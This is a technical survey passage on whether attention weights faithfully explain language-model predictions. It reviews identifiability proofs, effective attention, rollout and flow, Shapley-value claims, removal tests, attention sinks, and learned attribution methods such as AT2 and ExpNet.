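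In this design, a selector picks an extract from the text, and a separate classifier receives only that extract. If $E(x)$ is the extract from text $x$ and $f$ is the classifier, the prediction is

$$\hat y=f(E(x)).$$

Two texts with the same extract always get the same prediction, however complicated the classifier is, because its encoder can mix only the selected words. An attention heatmap does not guarantee that the prediction depends only on the highlighted words.

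The guarantee covers what the classifier read, but not how it used those words. If the extract is "what a waste of time", the prediction may have depended on "waste" alone or on the whole phrase. The guarantee is also less informative for longer extracts, since a selector that returned the entire text would satisfy it without explaining the prediction.

The guarantee also does not explain why the selector chose those words. The selector processes the whole text, so a word outside the extract can still change the prediction by changing the selection. Suppose a bail system's selector picks the most serious charge when a record contains the word "black" and the least serious one when it contains "white". The classifier receives only the selected charge, so the extract accurately shows its input, but replacing "black" with "white" in the record could still change the recommendation. Anyone auditing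 the system for racial bias would have to test the selector as well, for example by changing that word and comparing the extracts.

The selector can also encode the answer in its choice of words, as attention weights could in the word-level diagnostic, even if those words are sensible. If the selector ranks words by an earlier model's attention weights, it remains an open question whether those weights faithfully explain that model, but the guarantee about the classifier holds either way.

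## Mathematical results on what attention weights determine

The guarantee about extracted rationales follows from how the model is built, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. Similar reasoning settles some questions about ordinary attention weights. The simplest case is a classifier that reads each word in isolation and gives it an attention score $e_t$ and a token score $s_t$. Sun and Lu (2020) studied how a word's attention score and its polarity, which corresponds to the token score, develop during training. Jain and Wiegreffe list this study under the question of why attention is not a faithful explanation.

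As in the earlier account of random seeds, $z$ is the input to the output function. Its derivative is $\alpha_t(s_t-z)$ with respect to the attention score and $\alpha_t$ with respect to the token score $s_t$.

On a positive text, training pushes $z$ up by raising each token score in proportion to the word's attention weight and moving attention towards words with token scores above $z$. On a negative text it does the opposite. A word that is equally common in both classes keeps a token score near zero. Once the model classifies most texts correctly, this score is usually below $z$ in positive texts and above $z$ in negative ones, so the word loses attention in both. Attention therefore tends to settle on informative words, which supports using the attention heatmap as an explanation.

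Equally informative words can still receive different attention weights. Suppose two words always occur together, only in positive texts, and start with token scores of zero and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first training step raises the first word's token score three times as much as the second's. This puts $z$, the attention-weighted average of the token scores, below the first word's score and above the second's, so the next step moves more attention to the first word. The heatmap then shades the first word more heavily because of its starting weight, although both words carry the same evidence. This argument assumes that each word's scores can change independently, which they cannot in a BiLSTM.

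### Gradients and LIME in closed form

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive formulas for other explanations of a single-layer classifier and compare them with its attention weights. Their model uses the transformer's form of attention. Learned matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn each token's embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$ into a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_t$. The classification token provides the query $\mathbf{q}$, and each token's attention score is $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_t/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key. A softmax turns these scores into the attention weights, and the output layer receives the weighted average of the values. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the model averages their outputs.

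With one head, the token score is $s_t=\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{v}_t$ and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}=\alpha_t\Big(W_v^{\top}\boldsymbol{\theta}+\frac{s_t-z}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_k^{\top}\mathbf{q}\Big).$$

The part of the gradient with $W_k$ arises because changing a word also changes its attention weight. Jain and Wallace froze the attention weights, which removes that part. The remaining gradient is $\alpha_t$ times a vector that is the same for every word, so its size would rank the words exactly as attention does. In this model, that agreement would follow from the architecture, whatever the model had learned. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the link between gradients and attention may not hold in deeper models.

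For LIME, they obtain an approximation. With one head and a word that occurs once, LIME's coefficient for the word is about

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\big(\alpha_t s_t-\alpha^{\circ}_t s^{\circ}_t\big),$$

where $\alpha^{\circ}_t$ and $s^{\circ}_t$ are the weight and token score at that position in a text made up entirely of the placeholder that LIME substitutes for deleted words. The proof assumes a long text with no repeated words, bounded values and attention scores, and very many altered copies of the text for LIME to learn from. The model also has no residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and no non-linear layers besides the softmax. The formula still matched LIME's output closely on a review of 99 tokens with some repeated words.

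Both formulas include the output layer, which the attention weights leave out. If a word's token score is zero, its attention weight has no effect on $z$, yet a heatmap may shade the word heavily. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights alone. But the main term in LIME's coefficient is $\alpha_t s_t$, the position's contribution, so for this architecture the formulas support displaying contributions as much as using LIME.

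### Many layers, heads and queries

A transformer repeats this kind of attention in every layer, with a separate query for each token. The model adds the heads' output to the token's previous vector through a residual connection, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. From the second layer on, the attention weights multiply vectors that already contain information from other tokens.

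Jain and Wiegreffe count about 160,000 sets of attention weights for a 100-token text in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which has 40 layers of 40 heads each. With BERT, researchers often display only the last layer's weights from the classification token to all the other tokens, combined over the heads.

### Different weights, same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether a head's attention weights are identifiable, meaning that the head's output determines them. Let $A$ be the head's $n\times n$ matrix of attention weights for a text of $n$ tokens. The head's output is $AT$, where row $j$ of $T$ is token $j$'s value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix.

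A value has $d_v$ numbers, the head dimension, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$. In a text with more tokens than that, some rows of $T$ are combinations of others. There are then non-zero vectors $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ with $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}T=0$, and adding one of them to a row of $A$ leaves the output unchanged. These vectors form the null space of $T$, whose dimension is

$$n-\text{rank}(T)\;\ge\; n-d_v.$$

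The smaller BERT model has a head dimension of 64. For a text of 512 tokens, each row of weights can therefore change in at least 512 − 64 = 448 independent directions without affecting the head's output. Each row must also still sum to one, which leaves at least 447 directions. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions will not make a weight negative. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output.

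Here the head's whole output vector stays the same, rather than just a single output number as in the earlier count for a binary classifier, so everything the model computes afterwards is also unchanged. Neither count measures how far the weights can move. Brunner and colleagues note that they can hardly move in a direction that would lower a weight already close to zero.

In a text of up to 64 tokens, the head's output determines its attention weights if $T$ has full rank. Even then, the final prediction may not determine the weights, because later layers can turn different head outputs into the same prediction.

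### Whether a head could produce the alternative weights

Brunner and colleagues keep $T$ fixed and change $A$, much as Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights, so the objection that attention is not a primitive applies here too. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raise a mathematical version of it in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. The weights come from a matrix of attention scores, the products of queries and keys. If each key has $d_k$ numbers, the rank of this matrix is at most $d_k$. The head can produce alternative weights only if some score matrix of rank at most $d_k$ gives them, and Brunner and colleagues do not check this in their proof.

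Counting free parameters suggests that the limit removes most of the freedom but not all of it. For 512 tokens and a head dimension of 64, the null space leaves at least 512 × 447 = 228,864 free directions over the whole matrix $A$. Score matrices of rank 64 that lead to different weights form a family with

$$64\times(512+511-64)=61{,}376$$

dimensions. Keeping the head's output the same imposes at most 512 × 64 = 32,768 conditions, so at least 28,608 dimensions should normally remain. (This is a count and not a proof, since special cases can behave differently.) With keys of 32 numbers, the family has only 31,712 dimensions, fewer than the conditions, so there may be no alternatives at all. That agrees with one of the remedies that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose, which is to shrink the keys. The other is to enlarge the values to the size of the token embeddings. They report that classification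 performance does not suffer.

Even weights that satisfy the rank limit are alternatives for only one text. A trained head uses the same query and key matrices for every text, and the null-space argument does not show that one pair of matrices could produce alternative weights across a dataset. The objection therefore still applies to calling these weights rival explanations. As with Jain and Wallace's shuffling test, it does not challenge the finding that part of $A$ does not affect the output.

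### Effective attention and efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They split each row $\mathbf{a}$ into a component in the null space of $T$ and a component perpendicular to it, and call the perpendicular component effective attention:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\perp}=\mathbf{a}-\text{proj}_{\text{null}(T)}\,\mathbf{a},\qquad \mathbf{a}^{\perp}T=\mathbf{a}T.$$

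The token scores of 3, 3 and −1 in the three-word text can be treated as a $T$ with a single column. The weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) then both give an output of 2.6 and an effective attention of (0.41, 0.41, −0.14). The method removes the difference between the two sets of weights, as intended, but it also hides which of the two equivalent words the model weighted heavily. With one column, effective attention is always proportional to the token scores, so it doesn't show how the model distributed its attention. A real head has up to 64 independent columns, so its effective attention retains more of the original pattern.

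Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may be informative. In BERT, they found that effective attention was identical to the raw weights for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and correlated less with them as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, effective attention also lacked the raw weights' peak on the separator, the special token that marks the end of a text segment.

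Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention with a variant they call efficient attention. They add a column of ones to $T$ before projecting, which makes the projected weights sum to one. In the three-word text, both sets of weights become (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). They also claim that efficient attention weights are never negative and so always form a probability distribution. This is true for texts of two tokens but can fail for three. If the token scores are 0, 1 and 3 and the weights are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the efficient weights are (0.657, 0.414, −0.071).

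Naim and Asher argue that efficient attention is identifiable and so can support a faithful, counterfactual explanation, meaning that the prediction would have been different if the efficient weights had been different. For a fixed $T$, different efficient weights always give different head outputs, but they do not always give different predictions, because a binary classifier reduces the head output to one number, which can be the same for different outputs.

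They tested the idea on Wiegreffe and Pinter's architecture, not on transformers. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones barely changed the predictions, as the algebra requires. They also report negligible differences between the efficient weights of the base model and those of the trained adversary. In their appendix, however, one measure of the distance between these weights ranges from 0.15 on AG News to 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups, at least four times the corresponding distance between the predictions. The adversary has its own encoder and hence a different $T$, so there was no reason to expect identical efficient weights. For the counterfactual test, they replaced each weight $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$, and the predictions changed. This is a weak test because the new weights sum to $n-1$ instead of one, so no softmax could have produced them.

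### Weighting by the length of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the same product but keep the original weights. The head's output for token $i$ is

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(\mathbf{x}_j),$$

where $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is token $j$'s transformed value, or row $j$ of $T$. They measure each token's share by the length of the vector it adds, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(\mathbf{x}_j)\rVert$. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.3, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.8.

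In BERT, the separator token often gets a very large attention weight but has a short vector. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues see this as support for an earlier hypothesis that heads attend to the separator when they have no useful information to collect. A head's weights must sum to one, so a head can add little to a token's vector only by placing its weight on positions with short vectors. They also found that common words had shorter vectors, but a word's frequency was almost unrelated to its attention weight.

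Kobayashi and colleagues' measure assumes that a token with a longer vector contributes more to the output, which ignores the vector's direction. If two tokens add (5, 0) and (−5, 0) and a third adds (0, 1), the output is (0, 1). The measure would rank the first two tokens highest, even though their vectors cancel out. A vector's length also does not show whether later layers use what the token added.

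### Following attention through the layers

Effective attention and vector lengths both describe one layer at a time, so neither says which input words lie behind the vectors in the upper layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combine the weights of all layers to estimate this. They average the heads in each layer and account for the residual connection by giving the token's own previous vector half the weight:

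$$A=\tfrac{1}{2}W_{\text{att}}+\tfrac{1}{2}I.$$

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. It multiplies the proportions along each path from an input token to a position in a higher layer, then adds the products for all the paths. This is equivalent to multiplying the layers' matrices.

Consider two tokens and two layers. In the second layer, the first token has raw weights of (0.4, 0.6), which become (0.7, 0.3) after the residual adjustment. In the first layer, the adjusted rows are (0.6, 0.4) for the first token and (0.3, 0.7) for the second. Rollout gives

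$$0.7\,(0.6,\,0.4)+0.3\,(0.3,\,0.7)=(0.51,\,0.49).$$

The raw weights of the second layer favour the second token, but rollout slightly favours the first.

Attention flow treats the weights as capacities and finds the largest flow between the upper position and each input token. The smallest weight on a path limits how much that path can carry. For the first input token, the path through the first position carries 0.6 and the path through the second carries 0.3, for a total of 0.9. For the second input token, the total is 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7. Flow is much slower to compute than rollout, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text length, while rollout's grows with the square.

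Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because both methods leave out the values, the feed-forward networks and the differences between heads, and assume that the residual connection always counts for half. Rollout's rows still sum to one, so they look like shares of the prediction. The 2026 paper *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change. Abnar and Zuidema developed the methods for encoders. In a decoder, tokens cannot attend to later positions, which biases both scores towards the start of the text unless researchers correct for it.

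### Attention flow and Shapley values

Shapley values divide a payoff among players who produced it together. Each player's share is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could be added one at a time. These shares satisfy several fairness conditions. For example, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players who always have the same effect get equal shares. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) examined which attention scores meet these conditions when tokens are the players.

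Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that raw attention weights and rollout cannot be Shapley values if some tokens receive more attention than others. They claim that attention flow can be, if all the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. Their proof assumes that blocking one token does not affect the flow through the others, since tokens in the same layer are not connected to each other.

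Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, dispute this assumption, because tokens in one layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. The two-token example shows the problem. The flows are 0.9 for the first token alone and 0.7 for the second alone, but only 1.0 for both together, because the upper position's weights sum to one. If the first token joins first, it adds 0.9, and if it joins second, it adds 0.3. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

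$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9+0.3)=0.6,\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7+0.1)=0.4.$$

These differ from the attention flows of 0.9 and 0.7. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the flow only once, for the whole network, but that does not solve the problem, because a total flow of 1.0 can give the first token anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The token's score would depend on which flow the algorithm returned.

Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value, but they call this correspondence trivial. Under such a payoff, any list of scores consists of Shapley values, including one row of raw attention weights or the number of letters in each word. The result that raw weights cannot be Shapley values therefore depends on Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's assumption that the payoff is the total attention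 among the tokens present.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe that the choice of payoff is often the most important decision in Shapley-value attribution. In attention flow, the payoff is an amount of attention, not the model's predicted probability. Even with a sound proof, a token with zero flow could still affect the prediction through parts of the model that the flow network leaves out.

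## Tests of attention-based attribution in transformers

Vector lengths, rollout and flow turn attention into scores for words, but the mathematics doesn't establish whether a transformer's prediction depended on the highest-scored words. Researchers usually check this with a removal test, in which they remove those words, run the model again and measure how much its output changes.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, use two standard versions:

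$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{b\in B}\big(f(x)-f(x\setminus r_b)\big),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{b\in B}\big(f(x)-f(r_b)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for the class being explained, $r_b$ is the top $b$ per cent of words, and $B$ is the set of percentages. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.95 of being negative. The probability falls by 0.55, to 0.40, without the top fifth of the words, and by 0.05, to 0.90, with only those words. If a ranking is faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small.

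Eggen and colleagues set $b$ to 0, 10, 20 and 50. Comprehensiveness understates the typical drop because a setting of 0 removes nothing and the formula divides by five, although there are only four settings. If their code follows the formula, a score of 0.227 means an average drop of about 0.38 over the three settings that remove words.

### What it means to remove a word

Deleting "waste" from "what a waste of time" leaves "what a of time", which is unlike nearly everything in the training data. If the output changes, the test cannot show whether the missing evidence or the damaged sentence caused it. Eggen and colleagues replace words with a mask token instead. BERT's pretraining included mask tokens, but not in half the positions of a text, so masking that many words also produces unfamiliar input.

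Sarpong and Commey list such unnatural inputs among the common failure modes of attribution methods, and they show how much an attribution depends on how a word's absence is defined. A researcher can replace the missing word without regard to context, or average over the words that usually occur in that context. The two definitions agree in general only if the words are statistically independent, which words in a sentence rarely are. If "waste" is removed from "what a waste of time", the most likely replacement is "waste" itself, so under the second definition its removal would hardly change the prediction and the word would count as unimportant.

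Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, adds two objections to the removal test. A model may keep its prediction after losing an important word because other words or other routes through the network supply the same evidence. There is also no ground truth for checking the test itself. Agreement with other attribution methods cannot replace that ground truth, because the methods often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This makes the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found for attention weaker evidence against it.

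These objections apply more to the absolute scores than to comparisons between methods, because every method's top words are removed in the same way. A comparison can still favour a method that happens to pick words whose removal makes the sentence incoherent.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

Eggen and colleagues tested BERT classifiers of film reviews and news articles. One of their scores is raw attention, the weight that the classification token gives to a word, averaged over all layers and heads. Another multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how fast the output for the class would rise if that weight grew. Negative gradients count as zero. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the score for word $j$ is

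$$m_j=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}A^{\ell h}_{\text{CLS},j}\,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{\ell h}_{\text{CLS},j}}\Big),$$

where CLS stands for the classification token.

The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better). SHAP estimates Shapley values by masking many combinations of words and running the model on each.

| Score | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
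|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Attention × gradient, from all tokens | 0.152 / 0.191 | 0.115 / 0.229 | 0.086 / 0.201 |
| Attention × gradient, from the classification token | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

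Raw attention beats random scores on every dataset, so the weights carry information about which words matter. On SST-2, its comprehensiveness is about two fifths of the way from that of random scores to the best attention-based score. Weighting attention by its gradient helps a great deal, but so does using the classification token's row of the attention matrix. On IMDb, raw attention from the classification token has higher comprehensiveness than gradient-weighted attention from all tokens.

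The best attention-based score performs about as well as SHAP on SST-2 and somewhat worse on AG News. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many forward passes. It also doesn't use masked texts, whereas SHAP builds its explanations from masked texts like those in the test. On IMDb, it has higher comprehensiveness than SHAP but worse sufficiency. The test may be unfair to SHAP there, because Eggen and colleagues ranked words by the absolute size of their scores. If SHAP gives "brilliant" a large negative score for a negative verdict, the test removes it among the top words, which raises the output for that verdict instead of lowering it. The attention-based score cannot be negative, so it avoids this problem.

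Eggen and colleagues present their score as a Shapley value, but they acknowledge that the Shapley calculation only rescales the original scores. This is because they define the payoff of a group of words as the sum of the words' separate scores, as Metzger and colleagues did with attention flows. Eggen and colleagues also tried payoffs based on how words attend to one another. On sentences of at most 15 tokens, where they could compute these exactly, comprehensiveness was 0.176 and 0.172, compared with 0.209 for the simple sum.

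No part of this method is trained to look convincing. The test checks it against BERT's own output, so the result is evidence of faithfulness, subject to the doubts about masked text. Eggen and colleagues suggest that such tests may undervalue attention because its weights also reflect relations between words that may not show in the final output. They may be right about the weights, but anyone who uses a heatmap to explain a prediction is making a claim about the output.

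### Attention sinks

Gradients help because a weight alone says nothing about what the model collects from a position. A head's output at position $i$ is $\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(\mathbf{x}_j)$, where $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is token $j$'s transformed value. If $z$ is the model's output for a class, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=f(\mathbf{x}_j)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial\mathbf{y}_i}.$$

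This is small when the token's vector is short, or when the rest of the model makes no use of its direction.

Attention sinks are tokens that draw a large share of the attention yet contribute little. One example is the separator token in BERT, which has large attention weights but short vectors. In language models that generate text from left to right, the first token is often a sink, since every later position can attend to it.

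Averaging over heads can therefore be very misleading. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 heads give the first token a weight of 0.9, and that five others give 0.9 to a number the model is about to copy. These heads alone contribute 0.72 to the first token's average weight and 0.045 to the number's, so a heatmap of the averages shades the first token about sixteen times as heavily. But if the first token's vector has length 0.01 and the number's has length 2, each of the 80 heads adds a vector of length 0.009, while each of the five adds one of length 1.8.

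Leaving special tokens out of the heatmap, as Eggen and colleagues do, hides the most obvious sinks but keeps the heads that use them. A head with 0.9 of its weight on a sink spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the input. If the software rescales each head so that the word with the most weight is fully shaded, this remainder looks like a strong preference.

A sink can also contribute nothing to an output and still change it when removed. Suppose a single-layer classifier gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink with a token score of zero. The other words share the remaining 0.1, and their own weighted average score is 5, so the output function receives 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. If a researcher blocks the sink, the softmax gives its weight to the other words and that number rises to 5. A removal test would therefore rank the sink as important and a map of contributions would not, but both would be correct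 about what they measure.

### Attention in image classifiers

Attributions for images can also be checked against datasets in which people have outlined the objects. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 images. Attention rollout worked on only one, ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides an image into patches and has a classification token. The other seven lack the attention matrix that rollout needs.

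The table compares rollout with three other methods on that model. AttnLRP passes the output score back through the attention layers using rules designed to preserve its total. Grad-CAM weights the features of a late layer by their gradients. RISE covers random parts of the image and records the output. The first column of figures gives the share of images whose highest-scored point lies inside a box around the object. The next measures how well the scores match the change in output when the test covers parts of the image, and the last measures how much the scores change when the image changes slightly.

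| Method | Highest point in the object's box | Match with changes in output | Change in the map (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | −0.120 | 0.090 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | −0.025 | 0.926 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.013 | 1.939 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.089 | 0.186 |

Rollout was the most stable of all the methods on this model, but it hardly located the object, given that a randomly placed point would land in the box for 61 per cent of images. Its maps are nearly flat, which leaves them little room to change. Rollout also matched changes in output worst of the 13 methods. This ranking is only suggestive, because the differences between methods on this measure fell just short of significance after correction, and the significance test excluded rollout.

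Finding the object is also a weak test of faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on the background. Faithfulness correlation, a further removal measure, showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Scores for single images varied by about 0.23 around their mean, while the mean for every method on every model lay between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues limit this finding to their settings, in which they altered 224 features at a time in images of 224 by 224 pixels. This is less than half a per cent of each image and may be too little to affect the output measurably.

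Eggen and colleagues also applied attention to images, to test whether a concept such as stripes supports a class such as zebra. They trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of striped images from those of other images, which gave them a direction for "striped". For every patch, they calculated how the zebra output would change if the patch's hidden state moved in that direction, and multiplied the result by the classification token's attention to the patch. The score is the share of 200 images for which the average over patches is positive. They weighted patches by attention because information about a concept spreads over many patches in the deeper layers, while the classification token's attention becomes more selective.

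In most cases, the concept most closely related to the class had the highest scores in the deeper layers. But in the same layer, a dalmatian's spots supported the class in one picture and partly counted against it in another. No ground truth exists for which concepts the model uses, and Eggen and colleagues do not claim that their score is more correct than the original method without attention. The experiment shows that attention changes the scores, but not that it improves them.

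### Learning how much each head counts

A gradient adjusts every attention weight separately for each text. Learning once which heads to rely on takes less computation. Fernandes and colleagues chose heads by how well they helped to teach a student model. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) chose them by how well they predict the effect of removing parts of the input.

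Their method, AT2, explains text that a language model has written. The parts of the input that receive scores are called sources, and they can be single tokens or whole sentences. The score for source $s$ is

$$w(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that a head gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the generated tokens. Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, and these coefficients are all that AT2 learns. Training has four steps:

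1. Take a text and a sentence that the model wrote in response to it.
2. Remove a random half of the sources, on average, and record the probability that the model now gives to the same sentence. Repeat this 32 times.
3. For each removal, add up the scores of the sources that remain. This sum is AT2's prediction of how likely the sentence still is.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate better with the recorded probabilities (on a logit scale), over 2,000 texts.

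The coefficients start out equal, so AT2 begins as plain averaged attention and improves on it only as far as the removal results support. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new text requires no removals and takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on new texts in two ways. They removed the five highest-scored sources and measured how far the sentence's log-probability fell. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.05, for example, counts as 2.3. They also made further random removals and checked whether the summed scores ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. The second test is more demanding because it also covers sources with middle and low scores.

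The tests on summaries and answers based on supplied documents used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradient size, and about as well as a method that fits a new linear model to each text from many removals. Averaged attention was poor on Phi-3.5-mini, and earlier work had also found it accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. A heatmap averaged over all heads is therefore unreliable on an untested model.

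In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, adding that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 of layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. AT2 gave high scores to words related to the statement about the three field goals, but averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

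AT2 also did better than averaged attention on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, when the sources included the intermediate text the model writes before its answer. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. But the useful heads differed between models, so the coefficients have to be learned again for each one. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly.

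AT2 is both trained and tested on removals, so its success shows that attention can predict the effects of removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a source by blocking all attention to its tokens while leaving the text in place, which favours attention-based attribution. If no later position gave those tokens any weight, blocking them could not change anything, so a link between attention and this kind of removal is partly built in. Training also removes about half of all single tokens, which leaves the text badly damaged. AT2 still performed well on whole sentences, though, which is reassuring because removing a sentence usually leaves readable prose.

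A practical test gives some independent support, because it uses correct answers as the standard rather than probabilities computed on damaged text. HotpotQA questions require facts from two passages, which appear among irrelevant ones. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and ran the model again, its answers improved more than when they chose passages by averaged attention. However, the test measures how well a method finds useful passages, which may not be the ones the model relied on for its first answer.

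Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two limits of using attention for attribution. The scores are additive, so they miss effects that depend on two sources together. Attention also reflects all the likely next words, including those the model doesn't write. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, some of its attention will go to words that favour "dog", even if it then writes "cat". The researchers tested models with at most about eight billion parameters, and whether the method works as well in much larger models remains open.

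### Attention trained on what people mark

Mihaila also trains a small neural network on attention weights, but to predict which words people or another language model marked as justifying the label. For each token, the method, ExpNet, takes 24 attention weights from the last layer of BERT, one in each direction between that token and the classification token for each of the 12 heads. The network uses these to estimate the probability that the token is important.

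The three tasks are sentiment (SST-2), grammar (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). ExpNet is trained on two tasks and tested on the third. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts for sentiment and grammar, while people marked all the test texts. The F1 scores in the table measure agreement with the human marks.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
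| Attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest score on each task, but the comparison favours it because the existing methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens, while ExpNet could mark any number. On CoLA, where the fixed number was 15, raw attention marked every word that people had marked, but only 21 per cent of its marks were correct, which is about what marking almost the whole sentence would achieve. Random marking did better on CoLA than all 12 existing methods. On SST-2, ExpNet marked more than twice as many words as people did. A measure that uses only the ranking of the words avoids this problem. On that measure, ExpNet still came first on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods were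 slightly ahead on the other two tasks.

Even if ExpNet did better in a fair comparison, that would show only that its explanations are plausible to people. If BERT had classified a post as hateful because of a place name, a method that highlighted the place name would lose points. Mihaila prefers human annotations to removal tests partly because removing words damages the text, and regards agreement with people as the more principled standard where the stakes are high. Under that standard, an explanation of the bail system would score better if it hid the system's dependence on race. Mihaila also tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, which leaves out the errors that an auditor would most want to understand.

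One of Mihaila's results shows that an attribution can agree with people without being faithful to the model. In BERT's last layer, the attention from a word to the classification token affects only that word's final vector, which the classifier does not use, so these weights cannot have influenced the prediction. Yet on hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only these weights agreed with people better than the full version did, with an F1 score of 0.503 against 0.473. A word's hidden state may encode that the word is offensive, and its attention can reflect this without affecting the output.

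### From a heatmap to a mechanism

Some researchers study what a single head does across many texts instead of what attention shows for one prediction. Wu and others (2024), cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, identified "retrieval heads", which copy information directly from a long context into the model's answer. Attention has a clear function in these heads, since retrieval is the task on which Dong and colleagues' fixed attention patterns failed.

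To confirm a head's role by ablation, researchers disable the head without changing the input text. They may set its output to zero or replace it with an average, then check whether the model loses the ability in question. Because any damage might hurt performance, they compare the result with that of disabling the same number of other heads. They also test unrelated abilities to see whether the head supports the original ability in particular or the model's performance in general.

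AT2's coefficients do not provide this evidence because Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed words, not heads. A large coefficient therefore means that a head's attention predicts which words matter. The head might pass those words on, or it might attend to them while other heads copy them. In the football example, removing the 21 from the report tests whether the model would have written 21 without it, but testing whether a particular head copies numbers from reports requires removing that head, on many reports.

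Ablation can also miss a real mechanism. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the score of the correct word, which needs a score of 3 to be chosen. The answer changes only if we disable both heads, so disabling one at a time doesn't reveal their effect. Tests that remove words have the same redundancy problem.

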